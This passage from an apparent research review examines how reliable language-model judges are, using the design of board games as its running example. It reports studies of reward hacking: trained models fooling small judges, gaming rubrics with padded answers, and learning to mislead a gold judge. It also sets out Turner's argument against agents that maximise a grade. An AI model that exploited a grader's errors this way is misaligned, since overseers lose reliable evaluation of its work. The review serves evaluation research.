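| Feedback from a judge with the material | 88 | 78 | 86 |
| Only told to revise | 87 | 74 | 69 |
| Exact feedback from the scoring program | 90 | 81 | 91 |

The "material" was the instruction, the background knowledge for the question, or the statement of the arithmetic problem, depending on the task. A judge without it made the work worse on the first two tasks. The work also got slightly worse on arithmetic, but that could be due to chance.

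On the instructions, feedback from this judge led the model to meet 90 requirements it had missed and break 331 it had met. When the researchers only told the model to revise, it fixed 98 and broke 56. The bad feedback therefore did harm mainly by making the model change things that were already right. On a smaller set of responses, three rounds of such feedback lowered the share of requirements met from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

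In a less harsh test than hiding the entire instruction, the judge was shown what the user wanted but not the detailed requirements, and its feedback still lowered the score by 8 points. A company's judge could easily be in this position if it is shown the user's message but not the company's own rules.

Even a judge with the material helped only if its complaints were accurate. The judge in the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did not help with arithmetic, while Claude Haiku 4.5 improved results on all three tasks. The researchers recorded 83 predictions before the main experiments, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met their targets, so the measurements deserve more trust than the theory behind them. The measurements are still a good reason to check how often a judge's complaints are right before letting a program act on them.

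### Stronger judges and tools

Supporters of learned judges can reply that these limits will shrink. A stronger model can answer more questions itself, and a model with tools can look for the evidence it lacks.

Results on proofs partly support this. Naik and colleagues tested six models on competition proofs without reference solutions. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small model, to 87.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers then asked each smaller model for twelve verdicts per proof, using eight different prompts, and accepted a proof only if at least eight of the twelve were favourable. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%.

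One of the prompts the researchers found uses the judge's tendency to fill in gaps by having the model repair the proof and reject it if the repair is substantial. The final judges worked without references, but references had helped to design them, since the researchers developed their prompts on proofs for which they had human grades, reference solutions and marking schemes.

The newest comparison, Han, Zhou and Yuan's *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), includes a much stronger judge. It used 755 questions about a type of solar cell, with answers computed from a database of 45,441 devices. Six AI systems produced 4,530 answers, of which about 20% were correct. Three judges graded these with the computed answer, with the material the systems had retrieved, or with only the question and the answer being graded. The table shows each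 judge's agreement (kappa) with the correct verdicts.

| Judge | Computed answer | Retrieved material | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

Without the computed answers, Opus was a far better judge than the small models, so a stronger judge does narrow the gap. But Opus was still far from reliable, and its kappa was slightly lower than that of Qwen3-8B with the answers. Without the answers, both small judges ranked the worst of the six systems first. That system had looked nothing up and was right only 4.2% of the time.

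The retrieved passages hardly helped Opus because many questions were about the whole literature, such as the median efficiency of a group of cells, and a judge can't check a median over hundreds of papers by reading eight passages.

Records of a calculation were more useful. One of the six systems answered by querying the database. When Opus saw only the question and the system's answer, it accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers. When it could also read the queries and their results, it accepted 26.0%, because it could spot mistakes such as computing an average instead of a median. With the computed answer, it accepted 0.8%.

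Han and colleagues did not test a judge that could query the database itself. Such a judge might do much better, but it would compute its own reference answer. Better models and tools therefore help partly by letting the judge solve the problem, which fits the explanation that a judge needs the answer, whether it is given it or works it out.

A judge can also get the overall share of correct answers right while judging many individual answers wrongly. With the retrieved material, Opus estimated that 20.8% of the answers were correct, almost exactly the true figure of 20.4%. But it had rejected a third of the correct answers and accepted 9% of the wrong ones, and these errors happened to nearly cancel out.

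### When many answers are good

A reference helps less when good answers can differ from it. Kumar and colleagues compared two tasks. In the first, where good summaries can vary, a judge looked for factual errors in 632 sentences from news summaries, with a good human-written summary as the reference and the article as the source. In the second, it judged answers to questions with one correct answer, with a piece of background knowledge as the source. The table shows balanced accuracy.

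| What the judge saw besides the answer | News summaries | Questions with one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reference nor source | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Both | 0.618 | 0.903 |

The judge did best on the questions when shown the reference, but on the summaries the reference was no better than showing the judge nothing. Adding it to the article also removed most of the article's benefit. The judge wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences when it had only the article, and 70% when it had both.

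This is probably because two good summaries of the same article can report different facts. If the reference leaves out a fact, the judge treats a sentence stating that fact as unsupported, even when the fact is in the article. The researchers repeated the experiment twice with similar results, but used only one judge and one collection of summaries.

Two great board games can differ from each other far more than two good summaries of the same article. If a designer gave the judge chess as a reference, the judge might mark down a cooperative word game for having no strategy and no winner, and approve of a dull variant of chess. When a summary includes a fact that the reference left out, the judge can check it against the article. For a new game, the only comparable source is what happens when people play it.

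A marking scheme is more flexible than a reference solution because it can state what matters without prescribing one approach. Ma and colleagues tested six judges on proofs, and all six made smaller errors with only a marking scheme than with only a reference solution. Five did slightly better with the scheme alone than with both. The human graders treated the scheme as a guide and gave credit to valid proofs that used a different approach.

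This still depends on having solved the problem, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from the reference solutions, with experts helping to refine the method. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) says that reviewers of a new theorem usually have neither a scheme nor a reference solution, and that writing a good scheme without a reference solution is an open problem. A game designer could instead show the judge several very different good games, but that would help least with a game unlike any of them.

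## Whether learned judges survive new kinds of solution and optimisation

A program that invents board games will produce some that are unlike anything in its judge's training data. It will also keep the games with the highest scores, including any that score highly only because the judge is wrong about them. A more powerful search makes both problems worse, since it reaches stranger games and finds more of the judge's errors.

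### Pushing the score up

Overoptimisation means pushing a judge's score up until true quality levels off or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the word only when quality falls as the score rises. Both cases are examples of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

Measuring the effect properly would require a very large number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a large reward model in place of people and defined its score, called the gold score, as the true quality of an answer. This gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, the judges under test. A language model then wrote answers, a small judge selected among them, and the gold model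 scored the selected answers to show whether they were good.

The simplest search of this kind is best-of-n, which produces n answers and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. To measure how far this moves the output from what the language model would ordinarily write, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n it is

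KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Keeping the only answer (n = 1) gives 0, the best of 1,000 gives about 5.9, and the best of 60,000 gives about 10. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the gold score to zero for answers without any selection. The gold score then followed the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where α is how quickly quality improves at first and β is how quickly the judge's errors eat into the improvement. If α = 1 and β = 0.1, quality rises to 2.5 at d = 5 and is back to zero at d = 10. Beyond that point, the selected answers are worse than answers picked at random.

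With these values nobody would reach the peak in practice, because d = 5 takes about 200 billion answers. With a worse judge, where β = 0.25, quality peaks at 1 when d = 2, which takes only about 150 answers. If that judge picks from 60,000 answers instead, quality falls to 0.66. Someone using it to choose among board games written by a program would therefore do best to generate about 150 games.

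Gao and colleagues chose their formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, R = d(α − β log d). Larger judges and more training comparisons led to better gold scores, while judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using a larger language model to write the answers did not make the overoptimisation noticeably worse.

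Ordinary random error can't explain why the curve turns down. Suppose a judge's score for a game is the game's quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Games that score 4 points above average will then be, on average, 2 points above average in quality. The score exaggerates how good these games are, but higher-scoring games are still better on average. Quality can fall only if the errors follow a different pattern, such as being rare but enormous, or if the search reaches kinds of answer on which the judge is systematically wrong.

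The problem also occurs without a separate judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods.

### Newer judges

All of Gao and colleagues' models belonged to the GPT-3 generation, so better judges might have fixed this. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Haosen Wang, 2026) tested the idea on school mathematics by training two small language models to produce solutions that a judge would accept, without giving the judge the correct answers. The table shows the results for the smaller model (0.5 billion parameters) after 150 training steps with four of the judges.

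| Judge | Solutions accepted, before and after | Solutions correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Training tended to fool the more accurate judges less. Wang measured each judge's accuracy before training began, as how often it scored a correct solution above a wrong one. Across 12 combinations of judge and model, this accuracy had a correlation of −0.69 with how thoroughly training eventually fooled the judge.

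In a comparison that Wang planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead over the model was fooled 3.5 times sooner. This is evidence against the idea that a judge's lead matters more than its accuracy, but 12 combinations are too few to rule the idea out.

Even the best judge produced no detectable improvement in mathematics. Rewarding correct answers directly raised the larger model's accuracy by about 5 percentage points, so that model's lack of improvement was due to the judge. The smaller model showed no detectable improvement with either kind of reward.

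The accepted mistakes were often ordinary. In one problem, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model worked out these numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the solution.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with newer language models. Judges that gave a score immediately led to the familiar pattern, in which the judge's score kept rising while the gold score started to fall. Models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring earned very high gold scores, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the models had learned to mislead the gold judge. The same deception worked on the judge of a public creative-writing test.

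This exposes a weakness in experiments with a gold model. Gao and colleagues could treat its score as the truth because they had defined it that way. A strong enough search can exploit the gold model too, and someone has to read the answers to detect this.

### Newer rubrics

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same rise and fall with rubric-based judges, even though a rubric might make a judge harder to exploit by having it check only stated criteria. On medical questions from outside the training data, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%.

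Either the judge or the rubric could be at fault. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell which. They trained a language model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge or a strong one, and had a panel of three leading models apply the same rubrics to the same answers. If the training judge accepts something that the whole panel rejects, the judge is probably at fault.

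The panel rejected more of the weak judge's decisions as training went on. In medicine, it rejected 39% of the criteria that this judge, GPT-4o mini, counted as newly satisfied at the start of training, and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, most often accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

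The researchers then looked for faults in the rubrics by asking the panel to compare answers from before and after training with the strong judge. When given the medical rubrics, the panel's models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions, but without the rubrics they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

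The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain and only about 9% to things it should avoid. Listing the facts that a good medical answer mentions is much easier than listing every way an answer could be misleading or long-winded. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the weights, and the models on their panel may share some faults. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) also found that some aspects of quality got worse as the total rubric score rose, and that training favoured the aspects with the most criteria.

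A rubric for board games would probably have the same gap. It can include points for rules that fit on a page and for letting a losing player recover, but nobody can list every way a game can be dull. A search that is good at earning points will find some dull games that the rubric doesn't penalise.

### Answers from newer models

A judge can also fail without anyone trying to exploit it, because the answers it has to judge change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from older, weaker language models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. The main questions were competition mathematics problems, of which the weak models solved 17% to 26% and the strong models 42% to 50%. In each test, the judge had to choose between a correct and a wrong answer from the same model. The researchers trained nine judges,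 one for each combination of three base models and three training methods.

All nine judges did worse on the newer answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining them from the start on the newer answers helped every time, by up to 7.6 points.

Judges seem to do better on answers like those they were trained on, whether older or newer. The researchers also tested judges trained on the newer answers, and eight of the nine did worse on the older answers than on the newer ones. Stronger models may make mistakes that are harder to spot, which could explain the first result but not this one. The judges trained on newer answers still handled the older ones about as well as the original judges did, so replacing an old judge has little downside.

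The judges had more trouble with new questions than with new answers. The researchers tested them on new answers, both to questions from their training data and to questions they had never seen. Nearly all the judges did worse on the unseen questions, by as much as 10.2 points, and the largest base model had the biggest drops. Part of what looks like skill at judging may therefore be knowledge of particular questions.

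These drops are fairly small, and a judge that loses six points can still be useful. But the new questions were mathematics problems of the same kind as the old ones, whereas a new board game might have rules unlike those of any earlier game. Retraining is also easier in mathematics, where an answer key shows which new answers are correct.

### What a model learns from its judge

A judge's mistakes can also persist after the judge is no longer used, because training passes some of them on to the model. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied this in 814 training runs, which taught language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". A model earned 1 point if the judge accepted its answer, 0 if the judge rejected it and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering raised its expected score only when the judge was more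 likely than not to accept the answer.

One of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, could name the capitals of 187 former states, such as the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. After training with one judge, it refused to name 98% of them, although none of those questions had appeared in training. It still named the capitals of present-day states. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right answer for 94% of the refused capitals, so the training had not erased this knowledge.

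The cause was a small group of the 750 training questions. The model correctly answered twelve questions about former states, but the judge rejected eleven of those answers. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, so it wasn't badly wrong, but the researchers had set it to accept only answers it scored above 98%. They set the threshold this high because at its normal setting the judge accepted so many wrong answers that the model never learned to say "I don't know".

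To confirm that the twelve verdicts were responsible, Yue and Vance copied a judge's verdicts from a more lenient setting, where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did, and edited only those twelve by hand. The trained model refused 5% of the former-state capitals it knew when they marked all twelve answers as accepted, and 90% when they marked all twelve as rejected. In a stricter version of the experiment, rejecting four of the twelve raised refusals from 31% to 85%.

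After training, Llama also refused between 62% and 95% of the former-state capitals that its judge would have accepted, depending on the judge, so a slight difference in the judge's confidence had become a general rule in the model.

A majority vote of five judges still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the trained models lost 85% and 95% of the category. Voting cancels out errors that differ from judge to judge, but these judges mostly made the same ones. When one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three usually did too.

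Knowledge of individual answers hardly carried over to other questions, whether the judge's verdicts were right or wrong. When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question. Models trained with the answer key, or with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, chose which new questions to answer no better than the untrained model did when it sampled 32 answers and abstained if they disagreed. The grader's knowledge corrected only about one extra answer in a hundred.

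Yue and Vance's explanation is that a reward can only favour answers the model already produces, and the judge is not available when the model answers a new question. The model then has to rely on its own confidence and what it has learned about kinds of question. Rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own earlier samples worked about as well as using the answer key, and preserved about nine in ten of the capitals.

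The experiments covered short factual answers, and the researchers leave open whether the same thing happens in open-ended writing. If it does, a program trained to invent board games might stop proposing cooperative ones altogether because the judge used in training was slightly too sceptical of them, and the program's average score would not reveal this. In the experiment, neither the overall accuracy nor the overall rate of refusals revealed the lost category. Yue and Vance recommend counting a judge's rejections separately for each kind of question before training, but a designer can't do that for kinds of game that don't exist yet.

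A judge's general preferences can also be worth passing on to the program it trains. A judge that rewarded long answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs. Similarly, a judge with a sound preference for balanced games might train a program to make them.

### Whether a more accurate judge trains a better model

Developers usually choose a judge by comparing its verdicts with correct ones on a fixed set of answers. This comparison may not show which judge will be most useful. Liu and colleagues found that after training, their reasoning judges agreed with the gold model only slightly more than the other judges, yet the two kinds had very different effects on the models trained with them.

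Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the connection more systematically in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They used judges with rubrics to train small language models on medical and scientific questions, changing one feature of the judging at a time. One such feature was whether the judge marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. The ratings produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger of the two judges, even though that judge's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts.

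Ties help to explain this. The training method samples eight answers to a question and rewards each by how its score compares with the others. If six of the eight score 0.8, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, and if all eight score the same, the model learns nothing from that question. Rating one answer 7 and another 6 may be slightly inaccurate, but the difference still gives the model something to learn from.

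Accuracy still mattered in the other comparisons. Asking the judge to assess all the criteria at once usually made it less accurate and produced the better trained model in only 6 of 16 comparisons. Having the judge give its verdict before its explanation tended to improve both accuracy and training. Many of the differences between the trained models were small compared with the variation between runs.

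These findings are compatible with Wang's, in which accurate judges were harder to fool. A judge needs to be accurate on the answers that training will produce and able to tell those answers apart. A test on a fixed set of ordinary answers doesn't directly measure either ability.

Zhang and colleagues also used the judges for best-of-n selection, without any training. Selecting the best of four answers raised the average score by 7.8 points, and selecting the best of forty raised it by 17.2, with no sign of a peak. This suggests that the judges can withstand moderate selection, but forty is far fewer than the 60,000 that Gao and colleagues tried. The final grader also applied rubrics, so the experiment could not have detected the kind of fault that Mahmoud and colleagues found when they removed the rubrics.

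### The case against maximising a grade

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that better judges can ever fully solve the problem. He considers an AI agent that makes plans and a grader that evaluates them, and argues roughly as follows.

1. An agent that aims for the highest grade looks for whatever plan gets it, including plans that get it through the grader's mistakes.
2. In an open-ended domain, the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, there are already 10^20 plans.
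3. Nobody can build a grader that makes no exploitable mistakes on any of them.
4. A sufficiently capable agent will therefore find a plan that exploits a mistake.

Turner concludes that people should not build agents to maximise a grade. His argument applies to simple goals as much as to complicated ones. Making diamonds is a much simpler goal than making people happy, but a grader that scores plans for making diamonds can still be fooled.

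He illustrates the alternative with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could raise a boy who wants her to think well of his behaviour, or one who cares about working hard. At first they behave alike. Then the first boy notices that his mother, who has a crush on the gym teacher, rates his days a little higher when he spends time near the teacher, so he does that more and works less. The second boy has no reason to look for such mistakes in her ratings, because exploiting them would not help him work hard.

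Turner objects to agents whose whole aim is a high grade, not to grading itself. Someone who thinks of three ways to spend an afternoon and chooses the one that sounds most fun is using a grader, but isn't searching for ways to fool it.

Some critics reject the third step, or at least its importance, because a grader only has to be right about the plans that the agent can find. They add that the grader could read the reasoning behind a plan and reject any plan that would make the agent more capable without improving the grader. The experiments with language models give this reply limited support. Better judges were harder to exploit, but small models still found errors in much larger judges.

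A more damaging reply is that instilled values can be wrong in the same way as grades. Suppose a trainer wants an agent to care about diamonds, but accidentally rewards it for producing convincing pictures of them. The agent may come to value the pictures, and will then pursue them as vigorously as another agent would pursue a high grade. To prevent this, the trainer must be able to tell diamonds from pictures during training, which requires a good evaluator.

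Turner answers that values don't have to be perfect. An agent that cares about diamonds in a slightly flawed way does not go looking for the flaws, whereas a single overrated plan can ruin an agent that maximises a grade. His critic agrees that perfection is unnecessary, but worries about larger errors, in which the agent has learned to value the wrong thing. The model that refused to name the former-state capitals is a small example. It had learned the wrong rule in training, and when it refused, no judge was present and it was not trying to earn a grade.

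Turner is right that searching for the highest possible score is dangerous, even with a very good judge. But replacing the score with instilled values moves evaluation to an earlier stage, where the trainer's mistakes still matter. Instilling values helps most if the trainer can reliably judge the training examples but could not judge everything a powerful search might find later.

Another option is to search less hard. For instance, an agent could choose at random from the best tenth of a set of reasonable plans instead of always taking the plan with the highest score. Gao and colleagues' curve supports moderation, since quality rises before it falls. However, d in that curve measures how far the search has moved from what the model would ordinarily produce, so a more limited search also tends to find fewer unusual solutions. A program that picks the best of forty games may do well with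 an imperfect judge, but a kind of game that it invents once in ten thousand attempts will almost never be among the forty. Finding such a game takes a longer search, and it is the kind of game the judge has the least experience with.

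## Whether there is a shared standard of quality to learn

An automated judge can learn a standard of quality from people only if they share one. If most disagreement about open-ended work comes from differences in taste, as when some players love long board games and others hate them, somebody has to tell the judge whose standard to apply. But people also disagree because they are tired, careless or unsure. In that case, a judge could learn what their verdicts have in common and be more reliable than any one person.

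### Which theorems mathematicians single out

Mathematicians treat some theorems as more important than others and leave records of these choices. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Silvère Gangloff of the University of Ostrava used such records to measure how far the choices follow a common pattern. The study centres on the 237,115 hand-written theorems in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean. All of them have correct proofs, so a proof checker cannot separate the important ones from the rest.

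Gangloff gave the theorems three labels, each based on a different group's choices.

- A theorem is "marked" if the contributors who wrote its file put it among the main results at the top. There are 3,205 of these.
- It is "listed" if it appears on one of four lists, which include 100 famous theorems and the topics of an undergraduate curriculum.
- It is "named" if the note attached to it uses a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem". There are 1,684 of these.

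The groups mostly chose different theorems. Any two labels overlap on only 3% to 10% of the theorems that have at least one of them.

Gangloff then described each theorem by features that a computer can measure as soon as somebody has proved it. They include the length of the statement, how surprising its wording is to a language model, how much it resembles earlier results, the length of the proof compared with the statement, and the longest chain of earlier results beneath it. Another feature is how widely the proof draws on different areas of mathematics, measured by the entropy

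H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k,

where p_k is the share of the results it uses that come from area k. A theorem that uses only algebra has H = 0. One that draws equally on algebra and topology has H = 1, and one that draws equally on four areas has H = 2.

A theorem's score is a weighted sum of its features. The weights are fitted to the labels, so they reflect what mathematicians chose, whereas the evolved measures of interestingness described earlier were rewarded for leading a program to known concepts. Gangloff tested the weights on files not used to fit them.

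The test measure is the AUROC, the chance that the score ranks a labelled theorem above an unlabelled one from the same subfield. For example, two labelled and three unlabelled theorems make six pairs, and a score that orders five pairs correctly has an AUROC of 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. The table also shows results for an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-32B, which read each theorem's statement without its name and rated the theorem's significance from 0 to 9.

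| Basis of the ranking | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All features and the judge | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The combined features did better than any single feature. Adding how often later proofs used a theorem raised the AUROC by at most 0.003, so for theorems there was little benefit in waiting for data on later use.

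When the judge was also given the proofs, it did about as well as the features on marked and named theorems and 0.045 better on the lists. Gangloff attributes this lead to the judge's knowledge of the canon (the results people teach and survey), which no measurement of a statement or proof contains. Remembering famous statements would not explain the lead, because it was as large on the undergraduate topics as on the landmark theorems, and there was none on named results.

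These scores are well above chance but too low to pick out a handful of theorems. With an AUROC of 0.783, a marked theorem in a subfield with 10,000 unmarked ones would rank, on average, below about 2,200 of them.

### How much the groups have in common

To find out whether the three groups share a standard, Gangloff fitted one set of common weights together with a small adjustment for each group. The common weights' share of a group's signal is

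share = (AUROC with common weights − 0.5) / (AUROC with the group's own weights − 0.5).

For marked theorems this is (0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5), or 91%. It is 99% for the lists and 98% for the names. The common weights favour new results whose proofs are long compared with their statements, rest on a long chain of earlier results and draw on several areas. The groups can therefore have similar tastes and still choose different theorems.

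Giving each subfield its own weights made the predictions slightly worse. Algebraists and probabilists may still value different things, but the result suggests that any differences these features can detect are too small to make up for having fewer theorems to learn from in each subfield.

Individual mathematicians differed in taste, consistently but only slightly. Gangloff tested this using the theorems that mathematicians chose to state in the introductions of ordinary research papers. A mathematician's departures from the common weights in one half of their papers resembled those in the other half four to six times as closely as two random sets of papers from the same field resembled each other.

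The common weights also worked fairly well in libraries that other communities had built. On the 100 famous theorems in Metamath, an older library with a different logic, weights from Mathlib scored 0.769, and weights fitted to Metamath itself scored 0.778. But on Metamath's named results that are not named after a person, the Mathlib weights scored 0.416, worse than guessing, while Metamath's own weights scored 0.691. Many of these results are elementary laws, such as the commutative law, which people may name because they refer to them all the time rather than because they find them deep.

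The people in all these groups have a similar mathematical education, so they may agree because of what they were taught. This is not a problem for someone who wants a machine to find theorems that mathematicians will value. It would matter more to an engineer, because the data include no choices by people who use mathematics for other purposes.

### Later choices and new concepts

A judge of new work has to anticipate choices that nobody has made yet. Gangloff tested this by reconstructing Mathlib's lists from four earlier dates, fitting the weights to them, and ranking the theorems not yet listed. Those that curators added within the next two and a half years typically ranked above 87% to 89% of the others, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.85. The judge did even better. However, most of the additions were already part of the canon, so this mainly tested the ability to predict what curators would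 get round to adding.

Predicting citations is a harder test and closer to research. In 4,244 papers from 2010 to 2018, Gangloff compared the results that later papers cited by number with results from the same paper that none of them cited. The features scored 0.569, the judge 0.591 and both together 0.601. The authors' own emphasis, measured by whether they stated a result in the introduction and whether they called it a theorem or a lemma, predicted citations better, at 0.625. Adding the features and the judge raised that score by 0.025.

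The judge did not seem to rely on memory of the papers. Both the judge and the features predicted authors' choices better in 1,418 papers that appeared after the models were released than in older ones, though this is partly because the older files were less complete.

The method did much worse on new concepts, which is where new kinds of mathematics often begin. For the definitions that contributors had marked as important, the features scored 0.609 and the judge 0.549. The weights learned from theorems were almost useless, at 0.522. The best predictor was how much later work used a definition, at 0.677. This supports the view that people discover quality by trying things, at least for concepts, because a definition is valuable for the theorems it makes possible, and those don't exist when the definition is written.

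The features also couldn't reliably tell an important theorem from a dull variant of it. Gangloff had a language model write variants of 1,467 theorems, such as special cases and weaker versions. The features put the original first in 62% of the groups, but mainly by measuring how well a statement fitted the text before it in the file, which the contributors had written to lead up to the original. Without this clue the figure fell to 33%, against 21% for guessing. When the training data left out special cases, the special cases scored higher than the originals.

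Both judges in the study were models from 2024, and stronger ones might do better, especially on definitions. A deeper limit is that being singled out is only a proxy for being valuable. Teachers put a theorem on a curriculum partly because it is easy to prove in class, and a paper may cite a tedious lemma because a proof needs it. A well-known author's theorem attracts more citations than an equally good one by an obscure author. A beautiful result in a paper that few people read may get no label, and a judge trained on the labels would count it as dull.

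### Executive decisions

Business has no library of accepted results, and two good managers can recommend different things. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) measured how much experts agree about such advice. Forty-seven experts wrote 413 tasks based on cases from their own work in European companies. Six AI models answered each task, and two experts in the field independently graded the answers without knowing which model had written which. The graders ranked the six answers, scored each on a five-part rubric, and compared each with a checklist from the expert who wrote the task.

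The researchers measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Six answers make 15 pairs. If two experts put 10 of them in the same order and 5 in the opposite order, τ is (10 − 5)/15, or 0.33. An LLM judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, also graded all the answers.

| Ranking based on | Two experts | Judge and one expert | Judge and the experts' average |
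|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Rubric | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Checklist | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The judge agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with one another. Arnal and colleagues think it would be wrong to conclude that a judge represents the average expert better than another expert does. The judge overrated the best models and underrated the worst, with average rubric scores ranging from 2.72 to 4.54, compared with 3.04 to 4.14 for the experts. The researchers think this wider spread produced the stronger correlation.

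That explanation is incomplete, because τ depends only on the order of the answers, so stretching the scores can't change it except by breaking ties. A simpler explanation is that the judge was more consistent than the experts. Suppose every pair of answers has a correct order, and each expert independently gets it right 80% of the time. Two experts will then agree on 68% of pairs, which gives a τ of 0.36. A judge that is right 90% of the time will agree with each expert on 74% of pairs, which gives 0.48. Both τ values are close to the measured ones.

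But the numbers would be the same if no expert ever made a mistake and, for every pair, one expert in five had a good reason to prefer the other answer. The judge would then be siding with a majority that was no more correct than the minority. To tell these two situations apart, the researchers would need more than agreement figures. They would need to ask experts for their reasons, or have them grade the same answers again to see whether they change their minds.

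Some evidence suggests that graders share a standard when differences in quality are large. The ten harshest and ten most lenient graders ranked the six models in nearly the same order. For 33 of the tasks, the task writers also wrote answers, and graders who did not know these were human placed them above all six AI answers in 74% of rankings. The tasks may have favoured the human answers, since the writers had to revise each task until an AI model failed a good part of its checklist. Still, experts can usually recognise a much better answer, even when they agree only moderately on which AI answer is better.

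The experts agreed most when they graded against a checklist of what a good answer must contain. A checklist makes grading more consistent, but the graders are applying its author's standard, which they may not share.

### Creative work

People may agree even less about stories. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge made of three language-model agents that examine a piece of work from different angles and discuss it. In one set of tasks, the judge decided whether ways of solving practical problems with everyday objects were feasible, safe and effective. In another, it decided whether stories connecting a given beginning and ending were coherent, realistic and complete.

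Tan and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts on 50 solutions to practical problems and 50 stories with the majority verdict of human annotators. On the practical problems, the judge matched the majority 84.7% of the time, and the five annotators matched it between 80.0% and 84.7% of the time. On the stories, the judge matched the majority 83.0% of the time, and the three annotators matched it 74.7%, 75.3% and 87.0% of the time. The researchers conclude that the judge is about as reliable as a person.

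The annotators agreed about the stories less than the figures suggest. Each annotator's vote counts toward the majority, so three people tossing coins would each match it 75% of the time. If every verdict was a yes or a no, the three percentages imply that the annotators were unanimous on only about 37% of verdicts, compared with 25% for coin tosses. The judge was therefore mostly agreeing with two people against a third, and its 83% is weak evidence of whether there was a right answer.

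"Creative" can also refer to more than one quality. Tan and colleagues assessed both whether a solution works and how wide a range of ideas a model considers. To measure range, a program collected ten possible continuations at each step, grouped those with the same meaning and computed the entropy of the groups, so ten rewordings of one idea scored zero. When annotators compared models for breadth of ideas, this measure agreed with the majority judgment at a kappa of 0.56, while measures based on wording or similarity reached 0.34 to 0.49. Breadth was only weakly related to whether the solutions worked. Whoever designs a judge that gives one mark for creativity therefore has to decide how much each quality should count.

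Tan and colleagues warn that their judge may reject unusual solutions as infeasible because they differ from what it has seen. They also used the judge on research ideas but could not get enough specialists to check those verdicts.

### How a majority verdict hides a split

Researchers usually validate a judge by collecting several human verdicts on each item and counting how often the judge matches the majority. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how well this method works when more than one verdict is defensible.

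Suppose many players say whether each of three board games is fun, and two judges each answer the same question many times. The table shows how often the answer is yes.

| Game | Players | Majority verdict | Judge X | Judge Y |
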